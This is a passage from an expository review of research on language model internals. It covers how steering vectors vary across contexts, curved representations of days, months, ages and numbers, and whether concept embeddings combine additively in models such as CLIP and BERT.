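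They measured these factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, at five depths in each of four models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Capacity was concentrated in a small set of directions that varied with the context. The median effective number of directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1 per cent of the dimensions. The mean-difference directions for the concepts had 90 per cent more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38 per cent more.

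A context's responsiveness to steering limits the effect of any direction. When steering was weak enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability gained went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. The pattern was similar for random directions, so Shafran and Geva attribute it to the context rather than to the choice of vector. A vector for "trust" may therefore have little effect in a sentence where no word about trust would fit.

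To test alignment, Shafran and Geva calculated the locally best direction for each concept at up to 16 positions in each of eight neutral texts. In early layers, the best directions for one concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, they were more similar to each other than to the directions for other concepts, but the cosine similarities between directions for the same concept stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When Shafran and Geva applied the best direction from one context in another, it kept less than 10% of the local best direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

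They conclude that a fixed direction must vary substantially in its effect from one context to another. That follows, but a shared direction may still work. Suppose the most effective direction in each context is s + u. The vector s has length 1 and is the same in every context, while u has length 2 and is perpendicular both to s and to every other context's u. The best directions in any two contexts then have a cosine of 1/5, so pushing along another context's best direction gives only 20 per cent of the largest effect a push of that length can have. Pushing along s gives 1/√5 of it, or about 45 per cent, in every context. A direction taken from one context includes that context's u, whereas averaging the best directions over many contexts shrinks the u components and gives a direction close to s.

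Averaging helps only if the directions share a common part. In the later layers, where their cosine is 0.2, that part may be large enough to be useful. In the early layers, the directions are nearly perpendicular, so the common part must be small.

Low cosines also don't show that the network encodes the concept differently in each context, because the locally best direction depends on the computation that follows the activation and on which words are plausible next. Even at the last layer, where every token's score is an exactly linear function of the activation, the best push for a set of tokens changes with their probabilities. The push should raise "rely" in a sentence where "rely" is a likely next word, and "faith" in a sentence where "faith" is likely. Shafran and Geva count every token that occurs in their examples of the concept and never in the neutral examples, so each set contains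 many words. Some of the variation between contexts may reflect which of these words fit.

Their other experiments use fixed directions. In 16,000 passages of web text, they added each concept's mean difference and sorted the cases by the three factors. Low capacity reduced the concept's gain by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, while low alignment could turn the gain into a loss. The sign of the alignment sets the sign of the predicted effect, so losses in the worst-aligned cases are unsurprising. They still show that an ordinary steering vector fails the output-side criterion, which requires one vector to push the concept the same way everywhere.

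Shafran and Geva also use the analysis to build a better steering vector. For each concept, they average the capacity calculation over many contexts, keep the 128 directions with the most capacity, and train a linear probe, called a causal probe, using only those directions. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes improved the median steering score, which combines concept expression and fluency, by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama. Median accuracy in detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

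A causal probe is a single fixed vector, tested on continuations of 16 different openings. Its success means that averaging over contexts keeps something useful, even though the best direction differs between contexts. Causal probes often did no better than mean differences, which also come from averaging.

### When a single vector is good enough

A steering vector can be useful in practice without being the best choice in any particular context. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful single vector often exists, and that many reported failures come from adding it at the wrong layer or with the wrong strength. They searched over layers and strengths for 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each setting out of 100, using another language model's judgments of how strongly the responses expressed the concept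 and how coherent they were.

In Gemma 3 27B, the best scores ranged from 74 for "apathetic" to 93 for "professional". Each score is somewhat optimistic because it is the maximum over many noisy trials. The low score for apathy may have little to do with geometry, since instructing the model to be apathetic averaged only 64. The best layer also varied by concept, from 28 to 49, so if a study steers every concept at the same layer, a good direction can easily score badly because the layer doesn't suit it.

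Agreement between contexts helps to find the right layer. Robertson and colleagues restricted the search to the 15 layers where the difference vectors for a concept agreed best at the end of the prompt. The search then took an average of 8.2 trials, down from 13.7, to come within 5 per cent of the best score, and the best score barely changed.

They then asked why some concepts remain difficult. For each concept, they had computed 500 difference vectors, one for every combination of five contrasting pairs of instructions and 100 questions. Let γ be the average cosine between vectors that share a question, and A the average over all pairs. They define concept granularity as

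G = γ / A

If γ is 0.5 and A is 0.4, granularity is 1.25, which means vectors for the same question agree more than vectors for different questions. The concept's direction then varies from question to question, and the mean over all questions is a compromise between those directions. Values below 1 also occur, when changing the instructions shifts the direction more than changing the question does.

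Across the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score. Concepts with more rotation tended to be harder to steer and took more trials. This correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and the 60 cases are not independent, because the same 20 concepts were used in all three models. The concept with the highest granularity in Gemma 3 27B, a tendency to bring up the media, still reached 87.6, close to the average of 89.5 from direct instructions.

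Granularity alone is not enough to test context invariance. It is 1 when γ and A are both 0.8 and all the vectors nearly agree, but it is also 1 when both are 0.05 and the vectors are almost unrelated. Anyone using it for this purpose should report A as well.

Robertson and colleagues also divided the variation among the difference vectors into parts. On average, the question accounted for 42 per cent, the instructions for 16 per cent, and the combination of the two for 42 per cent. They read the first figure as a limit on any single vector. With five instruction pairs and 100 questions, unrelated random vectors would give expected shares of about 20, 1 and 79 per cent. The effect of the question is therefore real, but about half of its 42 per cent could appear by chance. All three shares describe variation around the mean vector, so they don't measure how large the shared part is.

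### Predicting when steering will fail

Agreement among difference vectors also predicts how reliable steering is in multiple-choice tests. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose difference vectors had higher cosine similarity with one another. It was also more reliable when the steering direction clearly separated positive from negative activations.

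Another of Braun's results is evidence against relying on cosines alone. Seven types of prompt gave steering vectors that pointed in distinct directions for the same behaviour, yet the vectors performed similarly well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Two clearly different vectors can still share the component that produces the effect, as in the example of s and u. When cosines between contexts are low, a transfer test should therefore come before any conclusion that the concept has no common direction.

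Agreement between difference vectors is less helpful for predicting how individual inputs respond. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, steered two models towards 100 concepts and recorded the strength at which each concept first appeared in the response to each input. The similarity between two inputs' difference vectors did not predict how much this strength differed between them (the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero). This result is compatible with Braun's, which compares different behaviours rather than inputs for the same concept. Noise in deciding when a concept first appears could explain part of the null result.

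Gao and colleagues explain the unpredictability by proposing that each concept has the same direction in every context, but that these directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. In their account, the change that would produce a fluent response with the concept for a given input is a weighted sum of many concept directions. This sum is the axis of an imagined cylinder around the input. A steering vector has one part along the axis and one perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part may strengthen the target concept or its competitors, depending on where it points. Different inputs contain different mixtures of concepts, so the same vector can promote the target concept for one input and hinder it for another.

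To test the idea, they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector separately for each input. The concept then took stronger steering to appear, and the text stayed coherent for longer, as the account predicts. A simpler possible explanation is that shrinking one part of the vector shortens the whole vector, which weakens all its effects. The central assumption is hard to refute by itself, because once the concept directions span the space, any difference is a weighted sum of them. Still, the proposal shows that uneven steering results are compatible with constant concept directions.

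Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, take the opposite view and let the direction vary. Their method moves activations along curved paths, so the push in ordinary activation space depends on the starting point. To show why this might be necessary, they took the activations of Llama 3.2 1B on questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, and clustered those for the non-corrigible answers. The clusters' steering vectors differed considerably from the global one.

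Some of that spread would arise even if every cluster shared one direction. Activations chosen because they lie far out on one side are likely to have partners closer to the middle, so the differences will point partly back towards the middle, which is a different direction for each cluster. Clustering by the content of the questions would avoid this problem.

Steering performance gives mixed support. Across eight traits in each of two models, the curved method beat a single straight vector in ten cases, lost in five and tied in one. For power-seeking in Llama, it raised the probability of the matching answer by up to 47 percentage points, against 16 for the straight vector. In the same model, the straight vector did clearly better for humour and rudeness, and slightly better for corrigibility. The cluster vectors for corrigibility in Llama had varied a lot, so variation in direction does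 not guarantee that a variable push will work better.

### From a local derivative to a whole relation

A derivative describes one activation and its immediate surroundings, but it can be turned into a claim about many inputs. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They looked at relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital. Let s be the activation for the subject at a middle layer, and F(s) the final activation from which the model predicts the object. Near one subject s₀, Taylor's theorem gives

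F(s) ≈ J(s₀)·s + [F(s₀) − J(s₀)·s₀]

where J(s₀) is the Jacobian at s₀. Smoothness guarantees this for subjects with almost the same activation as s₀, which is of no use for getting from France to Japan. Hernandez and colleagues computed the matrix and the bracketed vector for a handful of subjects and averaged each of them, obtaining a single matrix W and a single vector b for the relation. They then tested whether

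F(s) ≈ βWs + b

gave the same object as the full model for subjects they had not used. The constant β, which is the same for all subjects, compensates for the tendency of the averaged derivative to understate how much the output changes.

If the Jacobian rotated from one country to the next, averaging would blur it and the predictions for new countries would be wrong. The local approximation cannot fail in this way, and Golden's matrices are not put to this test because each text has its own. Even a successful map needs β, so it is not simply the derivative extended over a longer distance.

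Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For just under half of them, the linear map matched the model's own answer for more than 60 per cent of subjects. It failed for other relations that the model knew. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies in the data, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. The failures often involved relations with a wide range of possible answers, such as the names of people and companies. Merullo and others later linked such failures to rare pairings in the training text. In these cases the model still has a Jacobian at every subject, but no single matrix can replace them all.

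## How far a concept runs in a straight line

A single direction can work in every context but only for small changes in a concept. This would happen if sentiment followed the same curve through activation space in every kind of review. A steering vector computed from lukewarm reviews would then miss the glowing ones, so experimenters also need to test large changes in the concept.

Let h(z) be the average activation when the concept has the value z, which might be a strength, an age or a year. The path is straight if

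h(z) = h₀ + f(z)·v, where f increases with z

for every value that occurs in real inputs. Smoothness guarantees this only approximately, and only for values that lie close together. The function f allows for uneven spacing. If ages 10 and 20 lie further apart than ages 60 and 70, the path can still be straight, but a push of fixed length will add more years to a pensioner than to a child. Steady change is a stricter requirement, because f must then be linear in z.

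### Measuring straightness

The most direct measurement is a dose-response curve. The experimenter adds αv to an activation at a series of strengths α and records how the output changes. Probability is a poor scale for the output because the same effect changes it by different amounts at different starting points. If each unit of α raises the log-odds of a word by 1, one step can raise its probability from 0.02 to 0.05 or from 0.50 to 0.73. A linear effect therefore produces an S-shaped curve in probability and a straight line in log-odds.

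Using log-odds does not straighten every curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which small pushes to a model's activations barely changed its output and large ones broke it. Either could happen even if the concept's own path were straight, because later layers can respond unevenly as the push grows.

Another approach is to check whether the straight line between two activations stays close to real activations. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent personas, uses the ratio of the distance along the manifold to the straight-line distance. The two paths nearly coincide when the ratio is low, but the straight path crosses regions with no observed personas when it is high. The ratio is not very sensitive to moderate curves. A quarter circle is only 11 per cent longer than the straight line between its ends, although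 the tangents there are perpendicular. The ratio can also be too high, because a path traced through noisy averages zigzags.

Measuring how the tangent changes along the path is a more sensitive test of straightness. At several points along the concept's range, the experimenter subtracts the average activations for neighbouring values, then computes the cosine similarity between the resulting difference vectors. Neighbouring averages differ little, so noise can make even a straight path look crooked. Estimating each difference twice, from separate halves of the data, and comparing the two estimates shows how much noise alone lowers the similarity.

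### A point and its own tangent space

These measurements usually need labels for z, but the tangent-space test does not. It splits each activation h into P_T h, the part inside the tangent space at h, and P_N h, the part perpendicular to it. Mackey and colleagues tried the test on their small network for addition modulo 53.

In this notation, P_T h = h for a point h on a ray from the origin, and P_T p = 0 for a point p on a circle centred at the origin. An activation h = a₁c₁ + p that combines the two splits into a₁c₁ and p if c₁ is perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

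The small network had 16 dimensions, enough to keep the addition task and the list of numbers separate. Nearly all the variation from the addition task lay in four dimensions, two for each circle, and nearly all the variation from the list lay in eight. Language models cannot separate concepts this cleanly if they store many more concepts than they have dimensions.

An experimenter also has to estimate the tangent space. Mackey and colleagues did this in two ways. One method used Jacobians to carry small changes in the input forward through the network. The other took the main directions of variation among an activation's nearest neighbours. In the small network, the Jacobian method recovered the known split almost perfectly. The nearest-neighbour method gave a noisier result because the neighbours included activations from different parts of the manifold.

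Mackey and colleagues used the Jacobian method on language models to test which part of the activation carried recognisable content. They multiplied each part by an average Jacobian to the last layer and then by the output matrix to rank every token in the vocabulary. They then looked up the rank of a token that the model should have been representing internally, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. The table gives median ranks, where 1 is best. The value for all six sets of tasks is the mean of their medians.

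| Model | Tasks | Whole activation | Tangent part | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All six | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 35 | 6 | 12,942 |
| OLMo 2 7B | All six | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Arithmetic | 7 | 26 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All six | 24 | 19 | 279 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arithmetic | 7 | 17 | 16 |

Overall, the tangent part did better than the whole activation, and the perpendicular part did much worse. One set of tasks, about unstated themes such as emotions and genres, had by far the largest ranks, so it dominates the means. The readout is a linear map, so it could miss content that only a nonlinear computation can extract.

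Arithmetic looks like an exception in OLMo and Llama, but this may have more to do with the averaged readout than with the encoding. Mackey and colleagues connect the exception with other evidence that models do arithmetic on curved manifolds. However, the pattern disappears when the exact Jacobian for each input replaces the average one. The tangent part then has median ranks of 1 in OLMo and 2 in Llama, against 74 and 395 for the perpendicular part. The sample was also small, with only 25 arithmetic questions.

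Zero is a natural origin because these models rescale each activation by its length before using it. When Mackey and colleagues measured from the average activation in Llama instead, the tangent part's mean rank stayed at about 20, but the perpendicular part's mean rank worsened from 311 to 1,163.

The metric matters more, because it determines which directions count as perpendicular to the tangent space. Whitening rescales the space so that directions in which activations rarely vary count for more. With ordinary distances, the perpendicular part ranked the right token first in 6.5 per cent of cases. With whitening, this rose to 24 per cent, not far below the tangent part's 30 per cent. As with ordinary distances, the tangent part did better under two metrics based on effects on the output.

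### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for concepts that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, three of these groups represented the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

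A model can have such a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 and Llama 3 8B completed 29, so Engels and colleagues intervened on those two models. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the starting day to a point on a circle, with day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). They then moved that point to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. The plane of the circle is therefore enough to set the day the model uses, although the model may normally also use other copies of the information.

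They also set the activation to points across the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

If the model's answer depends on the angle, moving the activation in a straight line changes the answer unevenly. For example, a model might space the seven days evenly around a circle and always answer with the day closest in angle. Along the circle from Monday to Thursday, the answer is Tuesday for a third of the distance and Wednesday for another third. The straight line between the same points passes close to the centre, where the angle changes quickly, so the answer is Monday for the first 36 per cent of the line, Tuesday and Wednesday for 14 per cent each, and Thursday for the last 36 per cent.

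The main direction of variation in these groups is usually an intensity, which appears as distance from the centre, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the structure as a cone rather than a circle. If the tip of the cone is at the origin, every point lies on a ray that stays on the cone, so P_T h = h. The tangent-space test would then classify weekdays as linear, even though no single direction leads through all seven in order, because the test is better at detecting whether a feature scales than whether it is one-dimensional.

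### Along the curve or straight across

If a concept's path is straight, steering along it is the same as steering directly from one end to the other. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

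For every pair of answers, the researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve, then with each of 50 points along the straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the probability moved through the intermediate answers in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and around the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

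Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path through ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. An R² of 1 would mean these activations followed the original activation curve exactly.

| Concept | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line | R² of recovered path | R² of straight line |
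|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve has an advantage, because the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer, where ordinary-looking outputs are expected. But the two methods would have tied if those averages had fallen on a straight line, so the poor results for the straight line are still good evidence of curvature. The reverse experiment is somewhat weaker evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues searched only 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve.

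For both letters and ages, distances between answers along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between activations had correlations of only 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages with those same output distances. The near-perfect correlations don't show that the two curves have similar shapes, because 26 letters evenly spaced along any two open curves would have perfectly correlated distances along the curves.

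The benefit of curved steering also depends on the choice of curve. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks with paths learned from distances between the model's outputs, without labelling each prompt with its answer. Steering along these paths produced outputs that were closer to ordinary ones than the baselines' outputs were, 12 times closer for weekdays and 2.4 times for months, but further away for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues do not claim that the model contains a smooth manifold. Their data consist of a few hundred facts, each in about 21 paraphrases, so any curve has to bridge gaps between clusters.

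Sarfati and colleagues studied a quantity that can vary in small steps, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from the distribution, and after about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution closely. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. To shift the predictions from a mean of 300 to 500, they added half the difference between the average activations at 300 and 700. When this straight path reached a mean of 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

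The output formula does not make this widening inevitable. Averaging two final activations after the last normalisation step also averages their log-probabilities, up to a constant. If the two output distributions are exactly normal, with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100, the averaged activation produces a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. A model could therefore shift the mean by moving the activation along a straight line, without changing the spread. Llama's activations and outputs evidently do not match this ideal case.

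Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 got worse on pairs further along the range. They interpret this as a sign of curvature, but a probe with a fixed threshold would also fail on a straight path, because a cut between 300 and 350 leaves 400 and 450 on the same side. The test is evidence of curvature only if the experimenter finds a new threshold for each pair.

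A linear probe can read a concept even when its path is curved. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) examined Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Of all the functions of the release date, the one a linear probe could predict best was almost exactly the year itself. Probes could also predict several other functions of the year, and together these traced a curve. Curvature lets linear probes make more distinctions. On a straight line, a single cut can separate works before 1980 from later ones, but it cannot isolate the 1980s from the decades on both sides. A single cut can isolate them on a suitable curve, and Modell found that linear probes could approximately separate the decades.

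Adding vectors from this curve to the activations had some success in making the model give a chosen year as the release date. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20. The curve therefore contains information that the model uses, but this experiment does not show that moving the activations along a straight line would have worked less well.

### Counterexamples or linear features?

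Researchers disagree about what these curves mean for the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues present their circles as evidence against the claim that all representations are one-dimensional. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that a single global direction is often an inadequate description. Modell sees no conflict, because Modell takes the hypothesis to be that networks make important features accessible to linear projections, and curves do that well. Olah's definition, which requires addition and scaling but not a single dimension, also allows some of these curves.

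Engels and colleagues accept in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. This sense is very weak, because the averages for seven weekdays always fit into a flat space of at most six dimensions, however a network arranges them.

Scaling is a stronger requirement, because moving outwards from the origin has to strengthen the same value. There is some evidence of this for weekdays, since intensity appears as distance from the centre and Mistral seems to use the angle to determine the day. The steering experiments for letters and ages don't test scaling, because they compared movement along the curve with movement straight across it.

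Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "linear", but experiments can settle whether a network uses the whole curve or only the position along one direction. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking Qwen 2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. The activations for numbers lay on a curve, but swapping in the value from another prompt along a single direction at layer 13 could change which number the model chose.

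The researchers also moved the activation around a plane with one direction for each of the two numbers. The probability of the answer changed predictably, and its contours ran roughly parallel to the line where the model switches from one answer to the other. This dose-response test over most of the two-digit range supports a straight encoding of size. But the numbers in each pair were at least 10 apart, so the test did not include close comparisons.

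The model processes the straight encoding over two layers. Some neurons in the next layer compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and neurons one layer later combine the results. The finding is also limited because the researchers found some of the directions by optimising for an effect on the output, a method that can pick up shortcuts. They also showed only that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, so the model may have other ways to compare numbers.

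One result suggests what the rest of the curve might do. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations made the model treat the first number as larger, but did not make it answer 60.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, separated these two functions in a much smaller network. It reads up to 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and reports the largest so far at every step. This task requires both comparing numbers and identifying the largest. The network's number vectors formed a curve stretched along one main direction, which accounted for 70 per cent of the variance. Position along this direction increased almost steadily with the size of the number.

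Suppose the network has read 300 and the next higher number will be 500. Moving 300 to 700's position along the main direction should make the network treat it as larger than 500 and keep outputting 300 after 500 appears. Replacing the rest of 300's representation with 700's, while leaving its position unchanged, should make the network output 700 at first, then switch to 500 when it appears.

The prediction about identity held in 92 per cent of the cases that tested it, and the prediction about order held in 40 per cent. Each change barely affected the other function, and copying the whole vector transferred both almost perfectly. The main direction therefore mostly determines order and the remaining curved part determines identity, though the low figure for order shows that this separation is incomplete. Most of the failures involved numbers that were close together.

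On this account, a straight push and a push along the curve can both be right for the same concept, depending on what the network does with it. Comparing two ages may require only a position on a line, while naming an age also requires the curved part. Hindupur, Fel and Ba show that a network can work this way, but not how common this is in large models. The straight component depended on the design of their network, which compares numbers by taking dot products. When they replaced the dot products with a distance measure, the dominant direction for order disappeared.

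## Do concepts add when they are combined?

If concepts add, a researcher who knows how French shifts an activation and how praise shifts it can add the two shifts to predict the activation for praise in French, without having seen an example. Olah's definition of linearity includes this property, called "composition as addition". A concept can follow a straight line while everything else stays fixed and still lack this property, because its effect on the activation may change when a second concept changes too.

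To test it, arrange the inputs on a grid, with one axis per concept and one cell for each combination of values. The encoding is additive if every cell satisfies

h(z₁, …, z_k) = h₀ + u₁(z₁) + … + u_k(z_k)

where h₀ is the mean over the grid and each u depends on the value of one concept only. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call a set of vectors with this property decomposable. If each concept's vectors sum to zero, only one choice of u works: the average of all the cells that share a value, minus h₀. The same averages give the closest additive approximation when no exact fit exists.

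With two concepts and two values each, everything depends on the interaction term:

I = h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0)

It is zero exactly when the grid is additive. In the miniature model of film reviews, with the unfavourable English review as the starting point,

I = (4, 2, 4) − (3, 1, 4) − (2, 2, 4) + (1, 1, 4) = (0, 0, 0)

Suppose the favourable French review had the activation (2, 2, 6) instead of (4, 2, 4). Then I = (−2, 0, 2), which has length 2.8. This is longer than the step for praise alone (2) or for French alone (1.4).

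Fitting all four reviews at once hides much of this failure because the fit spreads the error evenly over them. The averages predict (2.5, 2, 5.5) for the favourable French review, only 0.7 away from the true activation. A researcher who used only the other three reviews would predict (4, 2, 4) and miss by the full 2.8. Tests on unseen combinations therefore reveal much more about whether concepts add than a good fit to known ones does.

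Additivity is also stricter than having one direction for each concept, because the vector a concept adds must have the same length in every context as well as the same direction. If praise added (2, 0, 0) in English and (3, 0, 0) in French, the direction would be the same in both languages, but the interaction term would be (1, 0, 0) instead of zero.

### Small changes and small grids

For a smooth representation, changes of size a and b in two concepts give

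I ≈ ab × ∂²h/∂x₁∂x₂

Halving both changes roughly halves the two separate shifts in the activation but quarters the interaction term. Any smooth representation therefore looks additive if the changes are small enough, as the curved toy model did for changes of 1. A useful test has to change the concepts by as much as they vary across real inputs. Replacing whole words usually does this, but adding a small multiple of a steering vector does not.

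The size of the grid matters too. Trager and colleagues show that an additive grid spans at most

1 + (n₁ − 1) + … + (n_k − 1)

dimensions, where n_i is the number of values of concept i. The mean contributes one dimension, and each concept contributes one fewer than its number of values because its vectors sum to zero. Three concepts with ten values each have 1,000 combinations, which must all fit into 28 dimensions. In a model with 4,096-entry activations, 1,000 vectors in general position would span 1,000. A two-by-two grid has to fit into three dimensions instead of four, which is a far weaker demand.

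However, a grid can fit into a few dimensions even when the concepts do not add. In the curved toy model, the arc lies in a plane, so a grid of any size spans at most four dimensions, but the concepts still interact.

If every cell held an independent random vector, the additive fit would still explain 2/3 of the variance on average on a two-by-two grid, because it can match two of the three independent differences between the cells. On the grid with 1,000 cells, it would explain an average of 27/999, or 2.7 per cent. So an R² of 0.6 is slightly below the chance average on the small grid, but strong evidence of additive structure on the large one.

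### Captions and pictures

Trager and colleagues looked for additive structure in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP turns each caption x into a vector u_x and each image y into a vector v_y, and the logarithm of their joint probability is u_x·v_y plus a constant. Adding vectors therefore multiplies probabilities. If the image vectors span the whole space, the caption vectors are additive exactly when the concepts in a caption are independent given any image. For a particular photograph, the odds of "red" against "blue" must then be the same whether the caption mentions a car or a house. As with parallel differences at a language model's output, additivity here depends on the output formula and what the model has learned about its data.

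One test used 28,175 captions, each combining one of 115 adjectives with one of 245 objects. An additive model represents them all with only 360 vectors, one for each adjective and each object. The average squared distance between a caption's vector and its additive approximation was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between the vectors of two captions. For captions about shoes, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58.

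An untrained encoder also produced partly additive vectors, with distances of 0.04 and 0.10 in the first test and 0.10 and 0.14 for shoes. Captions that share a word share part of their input, so some of this structure comes from the wording rather than from training. "King", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" avoid this problem because they share no words. Plots of their vectors showed a roughly additive pattern after training but not before.

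The approximation can be good enough in practice. On the first set of captions, the additive vectors identified the right combination of adjective and object for 11.5 per cent of images, compared with 7.7 per cent for the original captions. On shoes, the additive vectors did slightly worse, at 10.8 per cent compared with 12.4 per cent. The right caption only has to score higher than the others, so moderate errors in the vectors often don't change which caption is chosen.

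A competent model should fail to be additive for some phrases. Trager and colleagues found that an additive model fit worse for sets of phrases that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". They also gave an image generator the phrase "green house", where the noun affects the meaning of "green". When they replaced the phrase's vector with the sum of the mean vector and the average vectors for "green" and "house", the generator drew houses that were green. To represent greenhouses, a model needs an interaction term for this pair of words.

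Pictures avoid the problem of shared wording. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured additivity in the image encoders of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. They kept only the part of each embedding that linear probes for the concepts can read. Even in that part, about half of the variance was not additive. The additive fit had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

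They also trained linear probes on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. The more additive an encoder was, the better its probes did. Uselis and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the two, since the correlation alone could mean only that better encoders score higher on both measures. The theorem applies to concepts with two values and probes trained by gradient descent. If the probes classify every combination correctly after training on only some of them, and give identical probabilities whichever permitted selection of combinations they were trained on, then the embeddings must be additive. Real encoders fall well short of identical probabilities, so the theorem does not show that a useful encoder has to be exactly additive.

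A direction can also classify one concept well but combine poorly with others. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) scored bird pictures for single concepts, such as white and small, and used a linear model to predict from these scores whether a picture showed a combination of two. The predictions reached 0.81 out of 1 when the concept vectors were averages over labelled pictures, 0.51 to 0.66 with directions from six methods that find concepts without labels, and 0.45 with random directions. On simple rendered objects, one of the six methods separated individual concepts well but still did poorly on combinations.

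### Sentences, users and compound words

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding concept vectors predicts the embeddings of unseen combinations. They used 2,458 sentences, each labelled with the concepts it contains. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has labels for a location, a theatre name and a genre. The sentences contained 90 different combinations of 47 concepts. After averaging the embeddings for each combination, they left one combination out, fitted a vector for each concept to the other 89 averages, and added the relevant vectors to predict the missing average. They repeated the procedure with shuffled labels as a baseline.

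The table gives the cosine between the predicted and true vectors, and how often the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction. SBERT is a small network for comparing sentences, and BERT is an older language model.

| Embedding | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Right combination in nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, before the first layer | 0.89 | 0.78 | 59% |
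| SBERT, layer 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 66% |
| SBERT, last layer | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| OpenAI embedding model, output | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B, last layer | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 training steps | 0.88 | 0.77 | 55% |
| BERT, 2 million training steps | 0.95 | 0.91 | 48% |

With shuffled labels, the right combination was among the nearest five only 4 to 5 per cent of the time for SBERT's last layer, the OpenAI model and Llama, so the sums contain information about unseen combinations. The cosines alone are misleading. Untrained BERT has the highest cosine in the table, but its embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, so shuffling the labels barely changes the cosine.

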